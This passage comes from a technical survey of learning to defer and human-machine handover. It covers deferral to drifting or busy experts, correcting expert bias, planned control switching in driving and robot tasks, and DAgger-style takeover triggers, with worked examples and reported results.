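The weakness was already visible in one of Mozannar and Sontag's own tests, on artificial data much like the two-group example. With a linear model, their consistent loss did no better than training two separate models. A variant that learns to classify without the cases the expert gets right did 6.4 percentage points better. But this variant defers too readily. If the software is right 80% of the time and the inspector 70%, with independent errors, the variant still sends the gear to the inspector.

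Joint training helped more clearly when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of ten kinds of object, the jointly trained system reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for separately trained models. On a larger set of tweets, where the task was to recognise hate speech and offensive language, the scores were 92.9% and 92.4%.

Mozannar and Sontag also measured how much the rate of wrongly flagged tweets differed between African-American English and other English. The difference was 22.6 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 for a simulated expert alone, but combining the two by comparing their confidence raised it to 44.9. Joint training was not significantly better. A factory could have the same problem with gears from different suppliers, so it should check the whole system's errors for each supplier.

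### The answers that training needs

Every training case needs an input, the true answer and the person's answer. The true answer has to come from a more reliable source than the inspector, such as a dye test that makes cracks visible. The inspector also has to judge thousands of gears that the software could have handled, because otherwise there is no record of where the inspector does better.

The surrogate loss depends only on whether the person was right, so missing answers are easier to fill in. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the first set to predict when a person would make a mistake, then used its predictions in place of the missing answers in the second. The simulated person, whose answers came from real crowd workers, was right 95.2% of the time, while the combined system reached 96.3%. The classifier handled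 52% of the images itself and was right on 99.2% of those. Assigning images by comparing separate confidence scores gave 95.1%, no better than leaving every image to the person.

Madras and colleagues suggest collecting answers from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. This spreads the work, but the pooled answers reflect an average inspector, and the inspector on shift may have different weaknesses.

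### When the person's accuracy drifts

The rule so far assumes that the inspector's chance of being right on a given photograph is the same all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of normal scans they correctly called normal, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A model that recognised 78% of normal scans would do worse on those scans than the radiologists in the early morning but better in the late morning.

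Specificity rose back to 81.39% in the mid-afternoon and fell again, to 73.95%, late in the day. The study found no significant effect on how well the radiologists detected cancers. A third of its cases were malignant, far more than in ordinary screening.

Routine work shows a different pattern. *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* found that in a screening programme, specificity rose during the day while sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, gradually fell, though the differences were small. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million Norwegian screen readings and found that both true and false positives became rarer further into a batch. A tired reader may therefore raise more false alarms or miss more cancers, and a deferral system has to learn from data which of these happens.

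Mou and colleagues replace the person's fixed probability with one that depends on the time step $t$:

$$\text{defer when}\quad P_t(M_t = Y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_y \eta_y(x).$$

They estimate it with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next. At each step the network receives the current input and whether the expert was right on the most recent recorded case. In training the record covers every case, but in use it covers only deferred ones. A simpler version has no memory and learns a separate deferral output for each position in the sequence.

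All the main tests used simulated experts. The table compares both versions with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time. For the X-rays, it gives AUROC, the probability that a scan with a finding scores higher than one without.

| Task | How the simulated expert changes | Ignores time | Separate output per step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Collapses late in the session | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
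| Recognising objects | Lapses briefly, then recovers | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Recognising objects | Declines gradually | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays | Tires over a working week | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays | Tires over a week in an emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Hate speech | Declines steadily | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech | Warms up, then tires | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
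| Hate speech | Improves with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

Knowing the time mattered more than knowing the expert's recent results. In the object tests, withholding all feedback about the expert reduced the recurrent network's performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the pattern in training, but it still added at most about 0.6 points.

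The gains probably overstate what a typical workplace would see. The three experts in the object tests followed the accuracy of real annotators, but Mou and colleagues chose those annotators from 18 people, out of 2,571, whose accuracy had dropped by more than 10 points during a session. When the researchers replayed the three annotators' actual answers, the recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the last gain could be due to chance. For the X-rays, realistic drift was too small to change any deferral decisions, so the researchers amplified it and call the result a stress test. Tracking a person's accuracy helps only if it moves from above the model's accuracy to below it, or the reverse.

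A system that has stopped deferring to a tired inspector gets no evidence that the inspector has recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by sometimes choosing at random between the software and whichever experts are available. The algorithm is told only whether the one it chose was right. Under the paper's assumptions, its total regret over $T$ cases grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the average regret per case shrinks towards zero.

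*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models the person's accuracy as depending on how many cases they have already handled. Accuracy first rises as the person settles into the task, then falls with fatigue. Each deferral therefore affects how reliable later ones are, so the software has to plan ahead rather than treat each case independently.

### When reviewers have a queue

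Asking an inspector who has eight gears waiting costs more than asking one who is idle. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study this for language models whose doubtful answers go to human experts. The software sees a confidence level $j$ and the number of cases $b$ already waiting. If $h_j$ is the share of answers at that level that are right, the best policy is to defer when

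$$h_j < 1 - \frac{M_t(b)}{c_e}.$$

Here $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer, and $M_t(b)$ is the full cost of adding one more case to the queue, including the review itself and the extra waiting for this case and later ones.

In their main experiments, a mistake costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. The expert has a 35% chance of finishing a case in any round. For the last case of the shift, which delays nobody else, the expected wait is $(b+1)/0.35 - 1$ rounds, so

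$$M(b) = 0.25 + 0.03\left(\frac{b+1}{0.35} - 1\right).$$

When the expert's queue is empty, the software should defer any answer that is less than 69% likely to be right. The threshold falls to 35% when four cases are waiting and to 9% when seven are. So an answer with a 60% chance of being right should go to an expert with an empty queue, but not to one with four cases waiting.

The software doesn't know $h_j$ at the start, and it learns the right answer only for cases it defers, after the expert has reviewed them. This can trap it. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the software may stop deferring at that level and never discover that it was too optimistic. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, therefore uses a deliberately low estimate:

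$$\underline{h}_j = \text{the smallest } q \le \hat h_j \text{ with } N_j\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat h_j, q) \le \log T + \log\log T.$$

Here $\hat h_j$ is the share of correct answers among the $N_j$ answers reviewed so far, $T$ is the total number of rounds, and $\mathrm{kl}$ measures how poorly an accuracy of $q$ would explain the results. In a run of 100,000 rounds, 18 correct answers out of 20 count as an accuracy of 34%, so the software keeps deferring while the queue is short. With 180 out of 200, the estimate rises to 75% and the software stops doing so.

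Saketos and colleagues tested this on mathematical and medical questions. For a confidence score, they counted how many of 20 generated answers agreed. The score was almost useless on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time, and a smaller one 68%. A policy that took the score at face value had 20 to 65 times the regret of a less cautious version of KL-PBD. On the mathematical questions, where agreement was informative, the same policy was competitive.

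These tests assume that experts are always right and never rush. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who check fewer AI outputs when they are busy, because each minute spent on one case delays the rest. If inspectors behave this way, a long queue makes their answers less reliable as well as slower, which is another reason for the software to handle more cases itself.

### Asking without being bound by the answer

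In all these systems, whoever handles the case has the final say. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) instead describes software that can ask an expert and then correct the answer before using it. The paper's example is a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high.

Suppose software must estimate the length of a crack, and the loss is the squared error, plus 0.5 if it asks an inspector. The software's own estimates have an average squared error of 4. The inspector's estimates are 3 mm too long on average, with random errors of about 1 mm, which gives an average squared error of $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. Under ordinary deferral, asking gives an average loss of 10.5, so the software should never ask. If it subtracts 3 mm from each of the inspector's answers, the average loss from asking falls to 1.5, so it should always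 ask.

Montreuil and colleagues write the final estimate as

$$\hat Y = M + \Delta(M - h),$$

where $h$ is the software's own estimate, $M$ the expert's answer and $\Delta$ a correction that depends on how far they disagree. In the experiments $\Delta$ is a cubic polynomial, so it can remove a constant bias or rescale answers that are too extreme. The software chooses $\Delta$ before it sees the answer and improves it after each case, once the true value is known.

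The main difficulty is again that early results can mislead. While the software is still learning to subtract the 3 mm, the inspector's corrected answers remain poor. If the software stops asking the inspector because of this, it never learns the correction. The algorithm therefore gives a bonus to experts whose value is uncertain and allows for the correction being unfinished. Under the paper's assumptions, its regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt T$.

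On four data streams, three of them built on real weather records, the method had a lower total cost than seven methods that used answers unchanged. Its advantage over the best of these was 2–3% on two streams, 7% on a third and under 2% on the fourth. Much of this advantage probably comes from correcting the answers, because when Montreuil and colleagues added the same correction to a simpler rule for choosing whom to ask, that rule did equally well on three of the four streams.

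Letting the software overrule the inspector doesn't help with every kind of question. In the earlier example, the software gives a gear an 80% probability of being cracked, and the inspector is right 85% of the time. If the inspector's errors are independent of the photograph and equally likely on cracked and sound gears, an answer of "sound" lowers the probability of a crack to 41%. The software should therefore accept the inspector's answer, whether it is "cracked" or "sound".

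The experts in these tests were trained models and simulated sensors, whose biases don't change in response to correction, but people's biases may. An inspector who finds out that the software subtracts 3 mm from their estimates may start giving shorter ones, and the correction would then make good answers worse.

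## Planning switches of control during a continuing task

In a continuing task, such as driving a car or running a robot arm, a gate has to account for not only the current step but also what the action will lead to and who will be in control afterwards.

### Why case-by-case deferral falls short

Suppose a robot arm grips a gear in one step, while an operator needs two. The arm's grip is loose 30% of the time and the operator's 5% of the time, and a loose grip adds ten steps to the task. The operator should grip the gear, because this takes $2 + 0.05 \times 10 = 2.5$ steps on average, compared with $1 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4$ for the arm. A rule that compares only gripping times would choose the arm.

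*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) criticises earlier deferral methods for judging each decision by its immediate prediction and ignoring its long-term effects. Its own method learns a model of how the situation changes over time, and defers early if leaving the machine in charge could make later outcomes worse. The method achieved a better trade-off between long-term outcomes and the number of deferrals on synthetic, semi-synthetic and real data.

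Another reason to plan is that each handover can take time and attention. If a person takes control for one step, the team must then either keep that person in control, perhaps for work the machine could do with fewer resources, or spend time and attention on a second handover.

### A decision process with two layers

Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team via 2-Layer Markov Decision Processes*, treat the gate itself as a policy to optimise. Each step of the task runs as follows:

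1. The gate $g_t$ looks at the state $s_t$ and at who was in control at the previous step, $d_{t-1}$. It picks who acts now: $d_t = g_t(s_t, d_{t-1})$.
2. The chosen party draws an action $a_t$ from its own policy, $\pi_{d_t}(a \mid s_t)$.
3. The world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$.

The switching layer leads from the state to an action, and the action layer leads from the action to the next state. The gate in the first section's formula, $I_H(s)$, depended only on the state. The gate here also depends on who was previously in control, because a choice counts as a switch only if it changes who is in control.

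The total cost of an episode with $H$ steps is

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \big[\, c_e(s_t, a_t) + c_c(d_t) + c_x(d_t, d_{t-1}) \,\big].$$

The environment cost $c_e$ covers events in the task, such as collisions. The control cost $c_c$ applies at each step and depends on which party is in control. The switching cost $c_x$ is zero if control stays with the same party. Raising the control cost for the person gives the machine more of the work, but it does not enforce a limit on the person's hours. If a driver may work only four hours a day, the state also has to include the hours already driven.

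When the policies and the world's responses are known, dynamic programming finds the best gate by working backwards from the last step. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards, if the state is $s$ and $d$ was in control until now. Then

$$v_t(s,d) = \min_{d'} \Big[ c_c(d') + c_x(d',d) + \sum_{a} \pi_{d'}(a \mid s) \Big( c_e(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{t+1}(s',d') \Big) \Big],$$

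with $v_{H+1} = 0$. The single-case rule of the previous section amounts to leaving out $v_{t+1}$, the cost of everything that follows. Here $v_{t+1}$ depends on both the next state and the party now in control, so the recursion handles loose grips and switching costs together.

### A three-step road

In this example, a road has an easy step, a hard step and another easy step. The machine's expected costs are 0.5, 4 and 0.5. The person's expected cost is 1.5 at every step, including 0.5 for their time. The machine is in control at the start, and each switch adds a cost of $x$. The table omits plans that give the person the first step, since leaving the machine in control for that step always has a lower total cost.

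| Plan | Cost without switches | Switches | Total at $x = 0.5$ | Total at $x = 1.2$ | Total at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine throughout | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| Person for the hard step only | 2.5 | 2 | **3.5** | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Person from the hard step onwards | 3.5 | 1 | 4 | **4.7** | 5.5 |

Handing control back after the hard step saves 1 but adds $x$, so it is worthwhile only if $x$ is below 1. If $x$ is between 1 and 1.5, the person should take over for the hard step and keep driving, although the machine would handle the last step better. If $x$ is above 1.5, the machine should drive all the way, because $3.5 + x$ is more than 5.

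The recursion reaches the same answer. At $x = 1.2$, it runs from the bottom of the road to the top:

| Step | If the machine was in control | If the person was in control |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (easy) | Keep the machine: 0.5 | Keep the person: 1.5 (handing back would cost 1.7) |
| 2 (hard) | Switch to the person: 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 4.2 (keeping the machine would cost 4.5) | Keep the person: 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 |
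| 1 (easy) | Keep the machine: 0.5 + 4.2 = 4.7 | Does not arise |

A rule that considers one step at a time can choose badly at higher switching costs, even if it counts the cost of the switch. At $x = 2$, the hard step would cost 4 with the machine and $1.5 + 2 = 3.5$ with the person, so the rule switches to the person. At the last step, handing back would cost 2.5 and staying costs 1.5, so the person stays. The total cost is 5.5, whereas keeping the machine in control throughout would have cost 5.

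Longer roads change the thresholds. If the hard stretch lasts two steps instead of one, the person saves 2.5 on each step, and taking over is worthwhile up to a switching cost of 4. If two hard stretches are $k$ easy steps apart, letting the machine drive between them saves $k$ but adds two switches, so the person should keep control whenever $k$ is less than $2x$. At $x = 1.2$, the person should keep driving through gaps of one or two easy steps.

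### When a takeover may not happen

On this road, the person takes over whenever the plan requires it. In *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), by contrast, a person's attempt to take over from the machine succeeds only with probability $p$, for instance because the controls respond late. It always succeeds if the machine also requests the handover. The person's attempt costs $h$ and the machine's request costs $a$.

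Let $\Delta$ be how much lower the expected future cost would be with the person in control instead of the machine. On average, an attempt by the person alone gains $p\Delta - h$ over leaving the machine in control, and an agreed handover gains $\Delta - h - a$. Take $\Delta = 2.5$, $h = 1$ and $a = 0.5$. If $p = 0.9$, the attempt gains 1.25 and the agreed handover gains 1, so the machine does not need to ask. If $p = 0.3$, the attempt loses 0.25 and the agreed handover still gains 1, so the machine should ask. The published rule does not directly compare leaving the machine in control with an agreed handover, so it can choose the wrong one when $p$ is below $h/(h+a)$.

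In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) tested the approach on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target height in 30 steps. They simulated the person with a controller that corrected quickly but incurred a high penalty. The person's inclination to step in, $p$, was 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during most of the descent and 0.4 near the end, and the planner was given these values.

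| Strategy | Total cost | Switches | Share of time under the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned switching | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Person throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Machine throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Person whenever the error exceeds a threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Planned switching had a 6% lower cost than leaving the person in control throughout. More surprisingly, switching whenever the error was large did worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches, but this strategy switched only about half as often as the plan, so its timing is a likelier cause. In their model, the cost of a takeover rises with the drone's distance from its target, and this strategy triggers takeovers when the error is large. The next section covers better triggers.

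### Learning the policies while switching

A planner seldom knows how a particular driver behaves. Balazadeh and colleagues therefore developed UCRL2-MC, an algorithm that learns a gate over many episodes. It extends UCRL2, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm, and "MC" stands for multiple confidence sets. Before each episode it does the following:

1. Count how often each driver took each action in each state, and how often each action in each state led to each next state. Turn the counts into estimated probabilities.
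2. Put a margin around every estimate. The margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations behind the estimate.
3. Run the recursion backwards, using the most favourable probabilities that the margins allow.
4. Let the resulting gate control the next episode, and add what happens to the counts.

Suppose a driver in some state steered onto clear road in 80% of the recorded steps and into a cell with a car in the other 20%. Clear road has a cost of 0 and the car has a cost of 10, so the estimated cost is 2. With a margin of 0.2 on the total difference between two distributions, the planner can move 0.1 of the probability from the car to the clear road, which lowers the cost to 1. After four times as many observations with the same frequencies, the margin is 0.1 and the cost is 1.5.

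This optimism makes the algorithm try drivers it knows little about. If a driver turns out to be good, the gate keeps using them, and if not, the counts soon show it. Trying an unknown driver in heavy traffic does no harm in a simulation, but on a real road, or with a real robot arm near people, the algorithm would need a separate restriction on what it may try.

The margins are also wide. Suppose there are about 1,900 states, two drivers and three actions, and the guarantee is allowed a 10% chance of failing. A run of 1,000 ten-step episodes contains only 10,000 steps. Under the published formula, a driver must be observed nearly 3,900 times in a single state to bring the margin down to 0.2 after those episodes.

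### Why several teams help

Regret here is a gate's extra cost compared with that of the best gate for the same drivers. A gate with zero regret divides the work between them as well as possible, but the team still drives badly if both drivers overlook the same obstacle.

Over $T$ steps in total, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of UCRL2-MC is with high probability at most about

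$$H\sqrt{|\mathcal A||\mathcal S||\mathcal D|\,T} \;+\; H|\mathcal S|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,T}.$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$, $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\mathcal D|$ are the numbers of states, actions and drivers. The left term comes from learning the drivers' policies, and the right term comes from learning how the world responds. Both grow with $\sqrt T$, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the average regret per episode.

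Ordinary UCRL2 could learn the same gate by treating "give control to the person" as a single action and recording which state follows. Its bound is about $H|\mathcal S|\sqrt{|\mathcal D|\,T}$. For one team with three actions and two drivers, this is lower than the bound for UCRL2-MC, so learning the drivers and the world separately does not improve the theoretical bound in this case.

The advantage appears when several teams share an environment, such as ten people driving the same model of car on the same roads. UCRL2 records what follows when a particular person has control, which mixes that person's habits with the behaviour of the road. The record is of little use for the next driver. UCRL2-MC can pool everything it has learned about the road, because steering left from a given position has the same effect whoever does it. Only the drivers' habits have to be learned one by one. With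 $N$ teams, the bounds on total regret are about

$$\text{UCRL2-MC: } NH\sqrt{|\mathcal A||\mathcal S||\mathcal D|\,T} + H|\mathcal S|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,NT}, \qquad \text{UCRL2: } NH|\mathcal S|\sqrt{|\mathcal D|\,T},$$

where $T$ is now the number of steps per team. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|}{N|\mathcal D|}} + \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|}{|\mathcal S|}}.$$

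With 1,900 states, three actions and two drivers per team, the ratio is about 1.26 for one team, 0.43 for ten and 0.16 for a hundred. The omitted constants could change these figures, but the ratio would still fall as the number of teams grows.

### The driving simulation

Balazadeh and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane road in ten-step episodes. The car always moves forward, and whoever is in control steers left, right or straight on. Each cell of the road is clear, grass, stone or another car, with penalties of 0, 2, 4 and 10 respectively. Other cars are more common at higher traffic levels. The state consists of the traffic level, the current cell and the three cells that the car can reach next.

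The machine had learned to drive on roads without other cars. The simulated person estimated the cost of each of the three cells with a random error and steered for the cell with the lowest estimate. When the error has a standard deviation of 2, as it did for the single team, such a driver picks grass over a clear cell about 24% of the time, but picks a car over a clear cell only about once in 5,000 choices. As a result, the person drives better in heavy traffic and the machine drives better on empty roads.

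The algorithm ran for 20,000 episodes with one team. It learned to let the machine drive in light traffic and to hand control to the person as traffic increased. When there was no penalty for switching or for using the person's time, it chose the person more often. Its regret was similar to UCRL2's, and both grew more and more slowly. Regret grew at a constant rate when either driver stayed in control throughout, because neither driver improved.

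The next test used ten teams with the same machine and ten simulated people, whose errors had standard deviations between 0 and 4. Over 5,000 episodes, UCRL2-MC had much lower total regret than UCRL2, as the bounds suggest. The same happened on RiverSwim, a standard test problem with six states, both with 3 to 10 teams and with 100. On that problem UCRL2-MC also did better than UCRL2 when a single team had more members, but it did less well relative to UCRL2 when there were more actions.

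### Training the machine for its share of the work

The machine in these tests was trained to drive alone and then stayed fixed, and the algorithm only decided when to use it. This can limit performance, because a limited classifier does better if it can ignore the cases that a person will handle, as Mozannar and Sontag's two-group example in the previous section showed. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to continuing tasks in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* by training the machine together with the gate, which they call the triage policy.

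They build on options, a standard framework in reinforcement learning. An option is a policy that stays in charge for a while, such as "drive to the door", and a higher policy chooses between options. Here the two options are the person's policy $\pi_H$, which is fixed, and the machine's policy $\pi_M$, which can learn. The gate can interrupt either at any step, as soon as the other looks better. It compares the expected costs

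$$Q(s,\text{machine}) = c_c(\text{machine}) + \sum_a \pi_M(a \mid s)\,q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,\text{person}) = c_c(\text{person}) + \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid s)\,q(s,a),$$

where $q(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ and then letting the team continue. The gate usually picks the lower cost, and occasionally the other option so that learning continues.

The best machine depends on which states the gate will assign to it, and the best gate depends on what the machine can do, so training improves both a little at a time, in two stages.

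**Stage 1: recordings of the person driving alone.** The machine learns from these without touching the controls, so nothing can go wrong on the road. It adjusts its parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, M_t\, \frac{\pi_M(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_H(a_t \mid s_t)}\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_M(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \delta_t = c(s_t,a_t) + v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t).$$

Here $c$ is the environment cost, $v$ is the expected future cost and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. If an action turns out to cost 2 less than expected, $\delta_t = -2$ and the machine becomes more likely to take it. The fraction corrects for the person having chosen the action, so a swerve that the person makes with probability 0.2 and the machine with probability 0.6 counts three times. If the person never swerves, the machine cannot learn to swerve at this stage because the recordings contain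 no examples of it.

The weight $M_t$ should reflect how often the team would reach a state and have the machine drive there, but the published algorithm does not quite compute this. According to the proof in the paper's appendix, a state where the person always drives should not influence the machine's training. The algorithm still counts such a state if the machine was driving just before.

In stage 2, the gate switches control between the person and the machine during the real task, and training continues on the results. The machine learns only from the steps it controls. This stage also captures effects of switching that recordings of solo driving cannot contain. For example, a person who has just taken over may be slower or miss something. If so, the higher costs that follow train the gate to hand over to the person less often in such places, and train the machine to cope with more of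 them.

### What joint training added

Straitouri and colleagues used a similar three-lane road, with 20-step episodes and a view of six rows ahead. The simulated person always steered toward the next cell that appeared to have the lowest penalty, but overlooked some kinds of obstacle. In two of the three situations, the machine also had a blind spot. The researchers evaluated the policies on 1,000 random episodes.

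| Situation | Person overlooks | Machine overlooks | Control cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different blind spots | Cars | Grass | None |
| Person prefers to drive | Cars | Nothing | 1 for the machine |
| Handovers distract the person | Grass, and cars at the moment of switching | Stone | 1 for the person |

When the person and the machine had different blind spots, the team had lower costs than either the person or a machine trained to drive alone. The machine drove about 45% of the time. When the person preferred to drive, the team again did better than both, and the machine drove about 25% of the time, mostly to avoid danger. The machine could see every obstacle in that test, so it probably did poorly alone because of the control cost, which comes to 20 over an episode.

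These results show that switching helps, but they provide little evidence about whether joint training does. A better test compares the jointly trained team with a system that learned when to switch but used a fixed machine, trained beforehand to drive alone. That system did about as well as the jointly trained team in the first two situations. Joint training had a clear advantage only when handovers distracted the person. In one episode, the fixed machine could not detect a stone ahead, so the gate gave control to the person, who then failed to notice a car in the next lane. The jointly trained team left the machine in control at that point.

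The researchers ran each method only once per situation, so some of the differences could be due to chance. In the first stage, they also gave the algorithm the person's true action probabilities, which a factory would have to estimate from recordings.

Their formulation also lacks a switching cost. On the three-step road, this means $x = 0$, so the best plan is always to hand over for the hard step and take control back afterwards. The formulation can account for distraction only through its effect on the driving. The triage policy also depends on the road ahead but not on who was just in control, so it cannot distinguish a person who has been driving for several steps from one who is just taking over. Balazadeh and colleagues' gate takes this information as an input. They point out that their guarantees still hold if each driver has one policy for steps right after a switch and another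 for all other steps, though this requires learning more probabilities.

### From simulated drivers to real ones

All the human drivers in these tests were simulated. This matters because the algorithms need a lot of practice, which would tire a real driver. At one second per step, the 20,000 episodes for one team would take about 56 hours. The test with distracting handovers used 200,000 episodes of driving together, or about 1,100 hours, plus 60,000 recorded episodes of the simulated person driving alone.

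A factory would prefer a gate that works with a new operator from the first day. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this harder problem. The agent trains without contact with the expert, then must decide when to ask for help in an environment that has changed. The benchmark covers a range of environments, but its experts are simulated too.

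UCRL2-MC is also restricted to small state spaces because it keeps a separate count for every state. The driving test had only about 1,900 states because the car could see just one row ahead. A second row would add three cells and could multiply the number of states by 125. Straitouri and colleagues used six rows, which allow about 275 billion combinations of cells, so they had to use neural networks. UCRL2-MC's regret bound does not apply to neural networks.

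Both groups also model the person as memoryless, so the probability of each action depends only on the current state. A real driver's behaviour also depends on how long they have been driving, what just went wrong and how long ago they last had control. Mou and colleagues track such changes using the recent results of an expert who labels separate cases, but planning is harder because the gate's own choices affect the person's condition. Adding the missing history to the state restores the assumption, but the computation required grows quickly. The driving test has about 3,800 combinations of state and previous driver, and recording who drove at each of the last five steps would raise this to 60,000.

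Handovers in these driving models happen instantly. Balazadeh and colleagues note that real use may require modelling people's reaction times, and that operators may sometimes need to switch control themselves. Even a short delay can change the best plan. If the person on the three-step road has to take control one step early to be ready for the hard part, giving them control for the first two steps has a total cost of $3.5 + 2x$, and leaving them in control to the end has a total cost of $4.5 + x$. Using the person is then worthwhile only if the cost of each switch, $x$, is less than 0.75, half the limit without the delay.

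## Setting the trigger for a handover

The planned gates in the previous section require knowing, or slowly learning, what each driver does in every state. The gate on a working robot arm usually has less information. It has to turn the camera image and the policy's next movement into a number that rises when something is going wrong, and hand over control when that number crosses a threshold.

### Who should watch the robot

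The simplest gate is an operator who takes over when they see trouble, as in HG-DAgger. This fails whenever the operator looks away, and watching gets harder with several robots. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) tested this in *ThriftyDAgger* by asking ten people to supervise three simulated arms at once, each threading a ring over a peg. When people had to watch all three arms and decide when to take over, the arms finished 5.1 tasks per session on average. When the ThriftyDAgger software called them, people could play a card-matching game between calls, and the arms finished 9.2. Software helps only if it calls people at the right times. SafeDAgger, an older gate, led to 22 takeovers per session, compared with 8 for ThriftyDAgger, and the arms finished only 3.0 tasks.

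A software gate can rely on the policy's uncertainty, but then it misses cases where the policy is confidently wrong. The gate can also be a separate model trained to recognise trouble, but that model inherits the gaps and errors in its training examples. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) shows both failures on a single simulated drive. A gate based on uncertainty hardly reacted when the car was pointing the wrong way. A gate trained to imitate people's takeovers reacted strongly in a safe state, probably because people had been overcautious near danger.

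### Predicted disagreement

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built SafeDAgger to predict when the policy would act differently from the expert. They take recorded states with known expert actions and label a state unsafe if

$$\|\pi_R(s) - \pi_H(s)\|^2 > \tau.$$

A small network learns to predict this label from the policy's internal image features, so it doesn't need the expert's action during driving. When it predicts "unsafe", the expert drives, and the states where this happens go into the next round of training.

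In a car-racing simulator, steering ranged from −1 to 1 and $\tau$ was 0.0025, so a difference of more than 0.05 counted as unsafe. About a fifth of the initial examples were unsafe by this measure. With this gate, even a plain clone drove the test tracks perfectly, while the expert steered 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. However, the expert was a program that had access to every car's position and could take over instantly.

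Hoque and colleagues point out that disagreement is also a poor measure of danger. An arm crossing empty space can be 2 cm off the operator's path without harm, while a 2 mm error can ruin a grasp.

### Separate thresholds for taking and returning control

SafeDAgger uses the same threshold to hand control over and to hand it back, so control can switch back and forth repeatedly when the risk readings stay close to that threshold. The table shows six risk readings under two rules.

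| Rule | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.30 | Switches | Human steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.50 | Machine | Person | Machine | Person | Machine | Machine | 4 | 2 |
| Take over above 0.50, return below 0.35 | Machine | Person | Person | Person | Person | Machine | 2 | 4 |

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on the person as

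$$B = L \cdot C + D,$$

where $C$ is the number of switches, $D$ the number of human steps and $L$ the time one switch takes, counted in steps. The burden in the example is $4L + 2$ with one threshold and $2L + 4$ with two. Separate thresholds are therefore better if a switch takes longer than one step, which it will if the operator has to put down other work and walk over.

LazyDAgger takes control from the robot in the same way as SafeDAgger. Before returning control, it compares the person's movement with the one the robot would have made, and waits until the difference is below a stricter threshold. During training it also adds noise to the person's actions, for the same reason as DART. On three simulated walking and running robots, with trained networks as supervisors, it switched control 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger. Because takeovers lasted longer, the total burden did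 not always fall. It was lower at any $L$ on one robot, but only when $L$ was above 4.3 steps on another and 7.6 on the third.

In a test on a real robot, a person helped an arm smooth, align and fold a cloth. Over ten trials with each gate, LazyDAgger switched control 21 times, compared with 53 for SafeDAgger, but the person took 43 actions rather than 34. The robot and person together succeeded eight times with LazyDAgger and twice with SafeDAgger. The test used equal thresholds for taking and returning control and added no noise, so the gain came from checking the person's actual action before returning control. SafeDAgger relied on a prediction instead and often returned control too early.

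That check treats the operator's actions as correct. If the operator corrects the arm clumsily, the arm's better proposal counts as disagreement, and the operator stays in control.

### Novelty from an ensemble

A policy is least reliable in states unlike any in its training data. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, detect such states by training several networks on the same task and measuring how far apart their answers are. In ThriftyDAgger, each network trains on a different random sample of the human data, and

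$$\text{Novelty}(s) = \frac1D \sum_{j=1}^{D} \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\pi_k(s)_j\big],$$

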